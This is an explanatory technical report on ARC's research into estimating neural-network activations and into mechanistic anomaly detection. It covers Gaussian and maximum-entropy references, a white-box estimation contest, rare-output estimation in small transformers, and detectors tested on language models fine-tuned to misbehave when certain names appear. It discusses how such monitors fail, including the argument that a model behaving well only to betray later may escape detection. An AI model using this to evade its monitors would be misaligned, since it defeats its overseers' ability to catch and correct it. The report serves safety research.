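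The same thing happens for any fourth moment above 3, so it matters for heavy-tailed activations, which take extreme values more often than a Gaussian would. For example, suppose an activation is 0 on 99% of normal inputs and either 10 or $-10$ on the rest, so that it has variance 1 and a fourth moment of 100. A unit that responds only to one uncommon topic might behave somewhat like this. A Gaussian reference gives the values $\pm 10$ a surprise score 50 nats higher than it gives 0, although they occur on 1% of normal inputs.

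Adding the fourth moment as a constraint would not fix this, because it hardly changes the reference where the data are. It only adds bumps at values the activation never takes. Moving those bumps farther out can always raise the entropy, so no distribution reaches the maximum. Limiting the activation to a finite range would guarantee a solution, but if the range is wide, the solution piles up probability at the two ends.

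Fixing the average of $\ln(1 + x^2)$ works better than fixing the variance and fourth moment, because the exponential solution then becomes a density proportional to $(1+x^2)^{-\lambda}$, which has heavy tails. As with Wolf's die, the researcher has to choose a constraint that suits the data.

### Every five variables out of six

In another of the paper's examples, a researcher knows the joint distribution of every five of six variables and wants the average product of all six. A MaxEnt distribution does exist here, but Christiano and colleagues didn't know how to approximate its prediction in polynomial time, which roughly means with a running time that stays manageable as the problem grows.

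In a smaller version of the calculation, four units are each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The average product is 0.6 for every pair and zero for every three. These averages fix the joint distribution of any three units. The only unknown is $t$, the average product of all four. Setting the fourth cumulant to zero gives $t = 3 \times 0.6^2 = 1.08$, which is impossible because the product is never more than 1.

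For the MaxEnt answer, note that raising $t$ makes the eight patterns with an even number of $-1$s more probable and the other eight less probable. The entropy is greatest when the probabilities in the first group, multiplied together, equal those in the second:

$$(4.6 + t)^2\,(t - 0.2)^6 = (1 - t)^8$$

This gives $t \approx 0.46$. The calculation was easy because there were only 16 patterns. Six on-off units have 64 patterns, but six variables with 100 levels each have a trillion. A network also contains an enormous number of groups of six, and their answers would have to be consistent with each other.

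The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now uses cumulant propagation to estimate the average output of simple networks with randomly chosen weights. On average over the choice of weights, this is more efficient than sampling. Researchers improve the estimate by calculating more cumulants and don't need to find the MaxEnt values of the ones they leave out, so this later progress doesn't supply the missing method.

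### Networks that repeat or check a computation

Even a fast way to fill in correlations might not be enough, because researchers also have to decide how much of the network to model at once. The simplest plan is to go layer by layer. One starts with a Gaussian over the inputs, computes the mean and covariance after the first layer, replaces the true distribution with the Gaussian that matches them, and repeats this at the next layer. In 2024 ARC's researchers considered using this plan to estimate the chance of rare catastrophic outputs, and gave two examples in which it goes wrong.

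In the first, a function $h$ maps each input $x$ to a single bit. The bit is 1 on half of all inputs, but $h$ is so complicated that nobody can find a pattern in it. The first layer of a network computes $h(x)$ and passes it on together with $x$. The second layer computes $h(x)$ again and outputs 1 if the two bits agree, which they always do. But a researcher who models the first layer's output has to treat $h(x)$ as a coin flip unrelated to $x$. The bit computed at the second layer then looks like an independent coin flip, so the researcher predicts that the two bits will differ half the time.

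Suppose a network makes 20 comparisons of this kind, each with a different bit. The reference treats all $2^{20}$ patterns of agreement and disagreement as equally likely. A normal run, in which every pair agrees, gets a surprise score of 20 bits, and so does a run in which every pair disagrees. As in the parity example, the detector can't tell the two runs apart, although here the relationship missing from the reference is between layers.

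To avoid the mistake, the researcher has to notice that both layers do the same calculation and treat $h(x)$ as one coin flip that affects both. Doing this requires a single model of all the layers.

The second example is a problem for any such model. Suppose a network checks its own activations and outputs a warning if no input could have produced them. The warning never appears, because the network's activations always come from some input. But if the reference gives some probability to impossible combinations of activations, as a Gaussian does, the researcher will predict warnings.

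Allowing only combinations of activations that some input produces is too strict, because the reference would then have to describe the network exactly for some distribution of inputs. Suppose half the functions of a certain kind output 0 on all $N$ possible inputs, the other half output 1 on exactly one input, and nobody can quickly tell which half a function belongs to. A sensible estimate for the chance of a 1 on a random input is $1/(2N)$. Under this restriction, a researcher can't give that estimate, because a 1 can have positive probability only if some input produces it, and the researcher doesn't know whether any does.

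ARC's researchers therefore moved away from full probability distributions over activations. They suggested keeping only high-level properties, such as moments, and deriving estimates from those. The moments could be inconsistent, meaning that no distribution has all of them, as long as nobody knew of a specific contradiction. An average square of $-1.2$ would still be unacceptable, because it is obviously impossible.

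This is a serious departure from the MaxEnt proposal. The surprise score requires a full distribution, which MaxEnt would have supplied. A researcher with only moments can still compute a Mahalanobis distance if the covariance matrix is valid. But that distance no longer comes from a description of how the activations behave, so the researcher would need another reason to treat a large distance as suspicious.

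### Objections to ARC's agenda

ARC's researchers accept defaults that may be wrong because they expect to be able to correct them. They rely on a "no-coincidence principle", which holds that if a circuit does something that would be wildly improbable under the usual presumptions, there is a structural reason for it, and someone who finds that reason can use it to revise the estimate. This is plausible for the primes, where the fact that $x+2$ is odd explains much of the known correction.

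Finding true facts about a circuit doesn't always improve the estimate, though. Christiano and colleagues give the example of three unknown numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$, whose sum a reasoner estimates at 0. Someone then proves that the first is $+1$, so the estimate rises to 1. If the other two are both $-1$, the sum is $-1$, and the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2. Anyone who chooses which facts to present can exploit this, so a derived reference built from a selective list of correlations could be worse than one with no correlations.

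In a comment on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, Dmitry Vaintrob argued that ARC had made such arguments the foundation of its whole plan without results to justify doing so. ARC replied that this was probably the best critique so far. Vaintrob, who had worked with ARC for three months, at first thought it was a mistake to look for one system that combined logical proof with statistical estimates, but withdrew that objection after coming to see the no-coincidence principle as a source of real mathematical questions. Vaintrob still expects the approach to fail where a model hides its reasons as well as good cryptography would.

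David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, is more pessimistic. In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, ARC recommends his posts to readers interested in objections. The main worry in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025) is about facts that a network has simply picked up from its data. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama", and nothing inside the model explains why a man of that name became president, so researchers explaining the model have to take this as given. But if they may also take as given that the model behaves nicely whenever someone asks it to, their explanation covers nothing that matters for safety. Matolcsi didn't see how to decide which facts researchers may take as given.

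The same worry applies to the presumption of independence. In *Low Probability Estimation*, Matolcsi imagines a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Suppose each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together in about eight of every trillion prompts. If they always occur together, they do so in one of every 5,000 prompts, which is 25 million times as often. The true rate depends on what people type, so any analysis of the weights may fail to reveal it.

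ARC held that the estimate only has to reflect correlations the model has learned. Matolcsi thought this reasonable but never found out what it meant for a model to "know" a correlation.

In 2026 an ARC researcher replied that the plan had become clearer. The researcher now expects to explain everything about a purely computational system, including how much less often a chess program wins after losing its queen. Only facts about the inputs need to come from data, and the simpler those facts are, the better. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, but the fact that a particular model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model. ARC also argues that it is safer to learn about the data from samples than to learn about the model that way, because training has shaped the model to look good to people, possibly by deceiving them, and nothing has shaped the world's data like that.

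That division seems sensible, and it makes the derived reference partly fitted, as measuring the frequency of context A did earlier. Rare combinations are still a problem, because seeing each property twice in 10,000 prompts gives far too little data to measure how often all three occur together. The researcher would still need a default.

Matolcsi's objections to anomaly detection don't depend on how anyone fills in correlations. ARC grants that an unfamiliar defence of the diamond may cause a false alarm, but in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, from the same series, Matolcsi expects that a robber with a new type of drill could be enough to cause one. A detector that looks for unusual reasons might also miss a betrayal, because a model that behaves well only to gain power later has the same reason for its good behaviour as for its eventual betrayal.

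Matolcsi reported that ARC's researchers usually gave their ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success; Matolcsi's own estimate was about zero. ARC is still working on explaining why models perform well, but it acknowledges in its overview that nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that this part of the agenda is mostly on hold.

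## How accurate the Gaussian default is in random networks and small transformers

Covariance propagation treats activations as Gaussian at every nonlinear step, whatever their real distribution. ARC has measured how much accuracy this loses in networks with random weights, where it can check each estimate against the average of billions of runs. Other experiments test how closely activations in small trained language models follow a Gaussian distribution.

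### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted a more concrete goal than its earlier ones, which was to estimate a network's average output better than one could by running the network on random inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out the belief behind this goal, called the matching sampling principle. Averaging $N$ random runs gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by $N$. According to the principle, every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network itself, that would let an estimator achieve an error at least as low in the same time by reasoning from the network's structure. ARC calls such an estimator mechanistic, though it has no formal definition of the term.

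For example, suppose a circuit takes 100 input bits and outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, while a naive calculation gives 50%. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. If an explanation shows that only ten of the bits affect the output, the estimator can instead try all 1,024 combinations of those bits.

The first version of the principle allowed an explanation that just stated the answer. ARC ruled this out by requiring the estimator to answer a randomly chosen question about the network, with accuracy averaged over the possible questions. A more demanding version also requires that someone could find the explanation in about the time it took to train the network.

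ARC hopes to do much better than sampling when a network has a lot of structure. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, about three million samples are enough to estimate its probability at $10^{-18}$. Sampling the catastrophe directly would take around $10^{18}$ samples. This only works if the conditions are independent, and Matolcsi worried that they might not be for the untrue, unnecessary and unkind prompts.

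### Wide random networks

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start with the simplest case. Their networks have $L$ hidden layers of $n$ neurons, and each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and sets negative values to zero. They draw every weight independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $2/n$. The task is to estimate the average of each output over standard Gaussian inputs, given these weights.

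The Gaussian default has a good chance of working in random networks. Before the nonlinear step, each neuron's value is a sum of $n$ activations with independent weights. By the central limit theorem, such a sum is close to Gaussian when $n$ is large.

The algorithm carries cumulants up to some order $K$ from layer to layer, so $K = 2$ is covariance propagation. Wu and colleagues changed the 2022 method in two ways, because otherwise the error doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. They calculate each neuron's variance separately, because the approximation that works for covariances between neurons is poor for variances. When $K$ is odd, they also track one number that summarizes the next order of cumulants.

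With them, the mean squared error, in units of the variance of a single run, is at most about

$$c_K\left(\frac{L}{n}\right)^K$$

where $c_K$ depends only on $K$. Wu and colleagues proved the dependence on width for polynomial activation functions. The dependence on depth is a conjecture that roughly matches their experiments. For the Gaussian default, doubling the width divides the squared error by four, and doubling the depth multiplies it by four. The error of $N$ random runs is $1/N$ in the same units, however deep the network is.

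In their main theorem, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach a squared error of $\varepsilon^2$, while their best algorithm takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, provided that $\varepsilon^2$ is at most about $1/n^2$. The algorithm is therefore faster by a factor of $n$, but this holds for a fixed depth and a sufficiently large width, and the theorem includes no explicit threshold for the width.

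In networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions had about 1,000 times less error than sampling with the same amount of arithmetic. With four hidden layers, they had 10 to 100 times less error, and with eight, the version with $K = 4$ did worse than sampling. Tracking more cumulants could increase the error in narrow, deep networks. When compared by running time instead of arithmetic operations, the algorithms often did worse than sampling because the code wasn't optimized.

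### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then turned the problem of depth into a public contest. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC says that its methods break down as networks get deeper and that it is very confident someone can improve them. Contestants may use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expects the best methods to avoid sampling entirely.

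The *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, according to its official AIcrowd page, asks contestants to submit a program that receives a network's weights and estimates the average activation of every neuron. The score is the mean squared error in the final layer, multiplied by the share of the computing budget used. This multiplier has a minimum, so that an inaccurate program can't win by using very little compute. If a program exceeds the budget, all its estimates are replaced with zero.

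The warm-up round opened in May 2026 with networks of eight layers of 256 neurons. Phase 1 increased the depth to 32 layers, and Phase 2, which closes on 17 October 2026, uses 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). Both budgets allow about 65,000 runs of the network. The final ranking depends on networks that no contestant has seen.

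The Phase 1 scores below are therefore provisional. They come from participants' own write-ups, which don't all use the same networks. *Characterizing a systematic scale bias in Gaussian-closure activation estimation* (pscamillo, 2026) reports the scores for covariance propagation with and without a correction. *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) describes a more elaborate trained program that also tracks some third-order cumulants. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) gives the scores for plain random sampling and for a structured version that runs the network on inputs spread very evenly in all directions. The last entry, by Team Puffi, comes from a survey of the methods, *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026).

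| Method | Score, in units of $10^{-7}$ (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Covariance propagation | 75 |
| Covariance propagation with a correction factor | 24.5 |
| Pepper's program, without sampling | 19.5 |
| Plain random sampling | 6.5 |
| Structured sampling | 1.55 |
| Structured sampling with an analytic correction | 0.91 |

Sampling clearly beat the Gaussian default in Phase 1, contrary to ARC's expectation. Pepper answers "no, not yet" to the question of whether one can predict these activations better from the weights than by running the network. The mechanistic approach still helped, since Team Puffi's analytic correction reduced the error of its sampling estimates by about 18%. AIcrowd removed two entries whose far lower scores no published technique could explain. According to jamesrahenry, AIcrowd had not announced the results on the hidden networks as of 18 August.

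The Gaussian default did badly partly because it can't use a larger budget. One participant's estimate of the variance of a single run implies that covariance propagation was about as accurate as 480 random runs, while a sampler could make about 6,500 runs before the multiplier began to rise. In Phase 2, $L/n$ is eight times smaller, so the conjectured squared error of the default is 64 times smaller. An early Phase 2 entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), gives covariance propagation three-quarters of the weight and sampling one-quarter, and reports an improvement of about 25% over its baseline on the public networks. This is consistent with the default being more accurate in wider, shallower networks.

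### A bias that builds up with depth

An error equivalent to 480 random runs is still small, about 4.5% of an activation's standard deviation. On 100 official networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons, pscamillo found that covariance propagation overestimates the final activations by about 0.8%. Multiplying every estimate by 0.992 cuts the mean squared error by about two-thirds, and a factor estimated on 80 of the networks works equally well on the other 20.

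The bias is zero in the first layer, because a weighted sum of Gaussian inputs is exactly Gaussian. It then grows with depth and levels off near 0.8%. The tails also get heavier. Excess kurtosis (the fourth cumulant of a variable scaled to have variance 1) rises from the Gaussian value of 0 at the start to an average of 0.40 at the end, and is positive in 99% of the final neurons.

The bias comes from small errors in earlier layers, which alter the means and covariances that the calculation passes on. The last step isn't the source, because the final neurons' values before that step average about 3.2 standard deviations from zero. They therefore rarely cross zero, and the shape of the distribution hardly affects the mean. Another participant, jamesrahenry, tested this by supplying the true means and covariances at every layer, and reported that the score would then be 0.55 in the table's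 units, more than 100 times better than ordinary covariance propagation and better than Team Puffi's entry.

This result is encouraging for a fitted reference, because most of the error seems to come from calculating the means and covariances through the earlier layers, which only a derived reference has to do.

Participants disagree about how much higher cumulants help. Pepper supplied each neuron's true skewness and kurtosis throughout the network, and the squared error fell by a factor of 500. But when pscamillo used exact skewness and kurtosis in a similar correction, the estimates in deep layers got worse. pscamillo concludes only that this particular correction failed. In a separate test on 12 networks, the factor of 0.992 did slightly better than tracking all third-order cumulants and used about one five-hundredth of the compute.

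The factor is of limited use for a derived reference because nobody has derived it from the weights. pscamillo measured it by comparing estimates with sampled averages, and found that it changes with the network's width and depth. A researcher with a different kind of network would have to sample that network to find the right factor, and could then use the sampled averages directly.

### Small errors in the mean and large errors in the tails

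An alarm depends on improbable activations, and the Gaussian default can be much less accurate for these than its error in the mean suggests. Suppose a neuron's value before the nonlinear step has mean 0 and variance 1 overall, but is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.17 on half of the inputs and 0.80 on the other half. Its excess kurtosis is then 0.40, the value that pscamillo measured.

After the network sets negative values to zero, the neuron's true mean is 0.392. The Gaussian default predicts 0.399, an overestimate of 1.8%. The errors in the tails are much larger:

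| Distance from the mean, at least | Probability under the Gaussian | True probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 4.6% | 5.0% | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.27% | 0.52% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 1 in 15,800 | 1 in 3,200 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 107,000 | 16 |
| 6 | 1 in 507 million | 1 in 7 million | 71 |

The mean stays accurate because it depends mostly on common values, whose probabilities are nearly right. Far from the mean, almost all of the true probability comes from the half of the inputs with the larger spread. A Gaussian's tail falls so fast that increasing its standard deviation by 17% makes a value five of the original standard deviations from the mean many times more likely.

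An error in the mean matters much less here. The typical error of covariance propagation in Phase 1 is 4.5% of a standard deviation, and shifting a Gaussian by that much changes the probability of exceeding five standard deviations on one side by only about a quarter.

Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 such neurons and raises an alarm if any of them is more than five standard deviations from its mean. If the neurons are independent except that they have the larger spread on the same inputs, the Gaussian predicts a false alarm on about one normal input in 1,700, but the real rate is one in 108. The operator could discover this by testing the monitor on held-out normal inputs, and then raise the threshold. But guaranteeing a false alarm rate of one in a million would take about a million held-out inputs, and an operator who relies on a derived reference may not have them.

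Skewness adds to the problem. The final neurons in pscamillo's networks have almost no skewness on average, but only because about half are skewed in each direction. Pepper reports a median absolute skewness of 0.43 near the end of the network. Skewness of that size makes a value three standard deviations out in the longer tail about three times as likely as the Gaussian predicts.

Wu and colleagues tested tail estimates directly in random networks with four layers of 256 neurons. They used several methods to estimate the probability that a neuron's value exceeds 3, and compared them with sampling from 5,695 random runs. Sampling is nearly useless for an event much rarer than one in 5,695, because it usually returns zero and occasionally a large overestimate. For an event 100 times rarer than that, sampling's typical error is ten times the true probability, while cumulant propagation with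 $K = 3$ had an error of less than 30%.

Another method measured each neuron's mean and variance by sampling and assumed a Gaussian shape. It did better than sampling alone but worse than the methods that included the third cumulant. Calculating the mean and variance from the weights gave similar results, so most of the error came from assuming a Gaussian shape. A fitted Gaussian therefore avoids the bias that builds up with depth, but its tails are still wrong. For the rarest events, none of the methods did much better than guessing zero.

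### Rare outputs in small transformers

Trained language models are a harder test. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used three small transformers with one, two and four layers and 512 activations per layer. Other researchers had trained the models on web text and computer code. Wu and Hilton fed them random strings of tokens (words and word fragments) in eight styles, such as English words, Spanish words and Python code.

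The rare event was the model predicting one particular next token. The true probabilities came from about 4.3 billion runs, and the test included only tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use about 65,000 runs, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once.

A model predicts the token with the highest score. The Gaussian method records how far the target token's score is below the highest score, fits a Gaussian to this gap, and estimates the probability that the gap shrinks to zero.

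The independence method works with the last activations before the scores. It splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, one along an important direction and one containing everything else. It treats the parts as independent and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. If a one-in-a-billion token needs both parts to be unusual, and each is unusual about once in 30,000 runs, the method can find combinations that never occurred in the real samples. MaxEnt also assumes the two parts are independent when no constraint links them.

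Wu and Hilton compared these with two kinds of importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the target token more likely and then corrects for having favoured them. If the true probability is $p$ and the estimate is $q$, the loss is

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1$$

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. The average losses were:

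| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Independence | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, one token at a time | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, whole inputs | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The Gaussian method was barely better than giving every token the same probability, even though Wu and Hilton had adjusted its formula to fit the true probabilities. The method that assumes independence did better on average, but its accuracy varied a lot between styles. In the four-layer model, it reduced the loss from 2.70 to 1.57 for English words, but only from 2.48 to 2.43 for strings of hexadecimal digits. Using many more samples improved it only up to a point, which shows that the independence assumption was limiting it.

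Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied the same transformers. They object that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returns exactly zero for the rarest tokens. The independence method avoids zeros but tends to overestimate, especially for these tokens.

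Their own method needs an explicit reference distribution for the activations. It draws activations from the reference, moves them in stages towards the region where the target token is the model's top output, and multiplies the fractions that get through each stage. They tried a Gaussian and a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails. In matched tests during tuning, the median loss was 5.12 times as high with the Gaussian as with the Student-t.

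Apart from a change of scale, the Student-t is the heavy-tailed MaxEnt distribution from the previous section, which fixes the average of $\ln(1+x^2)$. The result is therefore evidence against the usual constraints on mean and covariance, not against MaxEnt itself. Better tails for each coordinate still left some severe underestimates, especially for hexadecimal strings. Parulekar and Liu treat the coordinates as independent after removing their correlations, and they attribute these underestimates to tails that still don't match.

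None of these experiments scored individual inputs as normal or abnormal. Importance sampling can't do that, because it estimates how often an output occurs and doesn't describe usual activations. It also fails when the inputs it needs are too hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed to be infeasible to reverse. Treating the output as random gives a good estimate of its probability, but a search for suitable inputs would find nothing.

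### From random weights to trained ones

Random networks are useful for finding errors in the method itself because sampling gives the correct answer, researchers can vary width and depth separately, and no learned structure complicates the result. If a way of propagating covariances fails in these networks, as the unrefined version did, it is unlikely to be reliable in general.

The Gaussian default's success in random networks is much weaker evidence about trained ones. The central limit theorem argument assumes that weights are independent, and training gives them structure. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that particular higher-order departures from a Gaussian can become much more important after training.

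The formula for random networks could be misleading for transformers, as the small ones show. The four-layer model has $L/n = 4/512$, or about 0.008, which is 16 times smaller than in Phase 1 of the contest. A large model with 32 layers of 4,096 activations has the same ratio. If the formula applied, a Gaussian calculated from the weights would predict average activations very accurately in both models. The poor results for rare tokens don't strictly contradict the formula, because it is about means. But Parulekar and Liu also found a few activations in the small models that were orders of magnitude larger in scale than the rest, which is hard to reconcile with a layer of interchangeable random neurons. Training may not be the only reason for the difference, because a transformer layer is more complicated than a layer in the contest and strings of tokens aren't Gaussian inputs.

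In one small experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a network with layers of eight neurons to imitate a random network with layers of 16, using covariance propagation instead of samples to estimate the error. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest the estimates may have become less reliable as the weights stopped being random.

ARC hopes to solve this by giving the algorithm "advice" about which higher-order departures from the Gaussian to track, and updating the advice at each step of training, but it has not yet shown that this works. Until it does, researchers who want a Gaussian reference for a trained model will probably have to fit one and test whether its shape is good enough to separate normal inputs from anomalies.

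## Gaussian detectors on language models trained to misbehave on cue

Researchers have tested Gaussian references on language models fine-tuned (trained further) to answer correctly in some contexts and by a faulty rule in others. They fit a reference to each model's activations in normal contexts, then check whether inputs that trigger the faulty rule get higher surprise scores.

The broadest comparison of such detectors is *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, by David Johnston, Arkajyoti Chakraborty and Nora Belrose. The detectors' performance ranges from perfect to no better than guessing, depending on the model and task.

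### Alice, Bob and the faulty rules

Each prompt names a character and asks a question with two possible answers. In the original 2023 version, the model answers correctly when the character is Alice and follows a faulty rule when it is Bob. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes the rule for addition as adding one to the first digit of every sum. For Bob, the model therefore rejects 12 + 14 = 26 and accepts 12 + 14 = 36. It still answers some of Bob's questions correctly, such as 12 + 14 = 99, which it rejects for both characters.

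For each of twelve tasks, Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned two open models of similar size, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Five of the tasks are arithmetic: addition, subtraction, multiplication, modular addition and squaring. The other seven concern capitals, authors, the hemisphere a city is in, city populations, science questions (SciQ), the sentiment of a text, and whether one sentence follows from another (natural language inference, or NLI).

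In the original version, every normal prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could succeed by checking whether the name was missing. Johnston and colleagues replaced Alice and Bob with 16 "Alice-like" names and 16 "Bob-like" ones. The trusted set contains only questions from the easiest quarter, with the first four Alice-like names. The test set contains questions from the hardest quarter, with the last twelve names of each kind. A detector therefore has to recognize normal behaviour on harder questions and with names that are not in the trusted set.

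Some models never learned the faulty rule on certain tasks. Johnston and colleagues say they excluded Mistral on modular addition and authors, and Llama on SciQ, hemisphere and authors. They also give no results for capitals. EleutherAI, the non-profit research group where Johnston and Belrose work, explains in the first of two research updates on the project that neither model became quirky enough on that task.

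### Three references and their constraints

Three of the scores in the study correspond to MaxEnt references with different coordinates and constraints:

| Score | Coordinates | Constraints | MaxEnt reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Activations in a layer | Mean of each, covariance of every pair | Correlated Gaussian |
| Diagonal Mahalanobis distance | Features from a sparse autoencoder | Mean and variance of each | Independent Gaussians |
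| Laplace density | Outputs of a normalizing flow | Average distance of each from zero | Independent Laplace distributions |

The first is the usual fitted Gaussian. A layer of either model has 4,096 activations, so the Gaussian has 4,096 means and about 8.4 million variances and covariances. The trusted sets were small compared with the number of activations, so the constraint rule sets the variance of some directions to zero, as in the example with 1,000 activations and 500 inputs. Johnston and colleagues dealt with this in one of their other scores by dropping every direction in which the trusted data didn't vary.

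A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active on any input. If the features correspond to separate concepts, ignoring their correlations may do little harm. Johnston and colleagues also tried counting the features that were active on a new input but never on the trusted set. A reference that treated the features as independent on-off units would give each of these an infinite surprise score, while the count gives each one point.

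A normalizing flow is an invertible function, like the one in the image model Glow. This one turns activations into values that should be independent and follow a Laplace distribution. If the only constraint on a value $z$ is that its average distance from zero is $b$, the exponential solution gives

$$p(z) = \frac{1}{2b}\,e^{-|z|/b}$$

The Laplace distribution has heavier tails than a Gaussian. When both have variance 1, moving from 0 to 5 adds 12.5 nats of surprise under the Gaussian and 7.1 under the Laplace. EleutherAI had trained the flow on the original Llama, before the fine-tuning, and kept its Laplace distribution fixed, so the constraints didn't come from the trusted set.

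For comparison, the study includes the local outlier factor, which checks whether a new input lies in a sparser region than its nearest trusted neighbours do, without using a fixed density.

### Quantum entropy and unlabelled test data

The quantum entropy score also uses the test inputs, but not labels for which ones are anomalous. Johnston and colleagues first whiten the test data with the trusted covariance, so that every direction would have variance 1 if the test data varied as the trusted data do. A direction with a larger variance may separate normal inputs from anomalies. The score is a compromise between the full Mahalanobis distance and the distance along the direction with the most excess variance.

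One formula that behaves this way is a weighted average. Let $z_j$ be an input's distance from the trusted mean along direction $j$, and let $s_j$ be the variance of the test data in that direction:

$$\frac{\sum_j w_j z_j^2}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_j = \exp\Big(\alpha\,\frac{s_j - 1}{s_{\max} - 1}\Big)$$

With $\alpha = 0$, every direction has the same weight, which gives the Mahalanobis ranking. As $\alpha$ grows, the direction with the largest variance dominates.

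Measuring distance only along the direction in which anomalies differ from normal inputs can greatly improve detection. Suppose a layer has 1,000 activations and the anomalies differ by four standard deviations in a single direction. The Mahalanobis distance also adds up random variation from the other 999 directions, so its AUROC is only about 0.60. The distance along that direction alone has an AUROC of 0.995.

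The detector needs many anomalies to find that direction. If half of the test inputs are anomalous, the variance in that direction is 5, which is easy to notice. If one in 1,000 is anomalous, the variance is 1.016, which could easily be lost among chance variations in the other directions. Johnston and colleagues call detection with a set of test inputs the offline setting, and compare it to collecting anomalies over time to reduce them later. In the online setting, a detector has only the trusted set and must catch an anomaly the first time it occurs.

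### Results by model and task

These are the mean AUROCs across tasks:

| Score | Uses test data | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum entropy | Yes | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Ratio of two Gaussians | Yes | 0.828 | – |
| Local outlier factor | No | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Mahalanobis distance | No | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Diagonal Mahalanobis, autoencoder features | No | – | 0.729 |
| Count of new autoencoder features | No | – | 0.737 |
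| Laplace density after the flow | No | – | 0.581 |
| Mahalanobis distance after the flow | No | – | 0.737 |

EleutherAI had earlier reported 0.871 for the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, so the score for this method depends somewhat on the details. The ratio divides a test input's density under a Gaussian fitted to the trusted set by its density under one fitted to the test set. The second Gaussian is an explicit background distribution of the kind Le Lan and Dinh recommend, but the ratio did hardly better than the Mahalanobis distance.

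Results differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In the next table, the Mahalanobis figures come from the layer with the best average for each model. This choice favors the Mahalanobis detector, because it requires knowing which test inputs were anomalous. An asterisk marks cases where the model didn't learn to behave differently for the two groups of names.

| Task | Quantum entropy, Mistral | Quantum entropy, Llama | Mahalanobis, Mistral | Mahalanobis, Llama |
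|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.984 |
| Modular addition | 1.000* | 1.000 | 0.955* | 1.000 |
| Squaring | – | 1.000 | – | 0.915 |
| Population | 1.000 | 0.538 | 0.947 | 0.621 |
| Hemisphere | 1.000 | 0.622* | 0.796 | 0.616* |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.789 | 0.718 | 0.503 |
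| NLI | 0.814 | 0.571* | 0.726 | 0.531* |
| SciQ | 0.637 | 0.386* | 0.384 | 0.517* |

Both detectors did very well on arithmetic. On the other tasks, quantum entropy worked for most of the Mistral models, but neither detector worked reliably for Llama.

The published averages for quantum entropy, 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama, appear to include cases that Johnston and colleagues say they excluded, since averaging every row gives exactly those figures. Without the excluded cases, the averages are 0.928 for Mistral and 0.862 for Llama. Llama also failed to learn the faulty rule for NLI, and leaving out that task too raises its average to 0.904. Much of the gap between the models therefore comes from tasks where Llama had no faulty behaviour to detect. But Llama did learn the faulty rule for populations, and quantum entropy did little better than guessing on that task.

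In its second update, EleutherAI called the Llama results discouraging. Llama was less confident in its quirky answers than Mistral was, but it was still clearly quirky on some of the tasks where detection failed. EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect, and it made the work a lower priority.

On each task, a Gaussian refitted to the trusted set after the flow had transformed the activations gave almost the same result as a Gaussian over the raw activations. The fixed Laplace density did much worse, probably because fine-tuning or the unusual prompts had moved the transformed activations away from it. Its constraint values were out of date, so this result is a poor test of the Laplace shape.

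### New names and reversed answers

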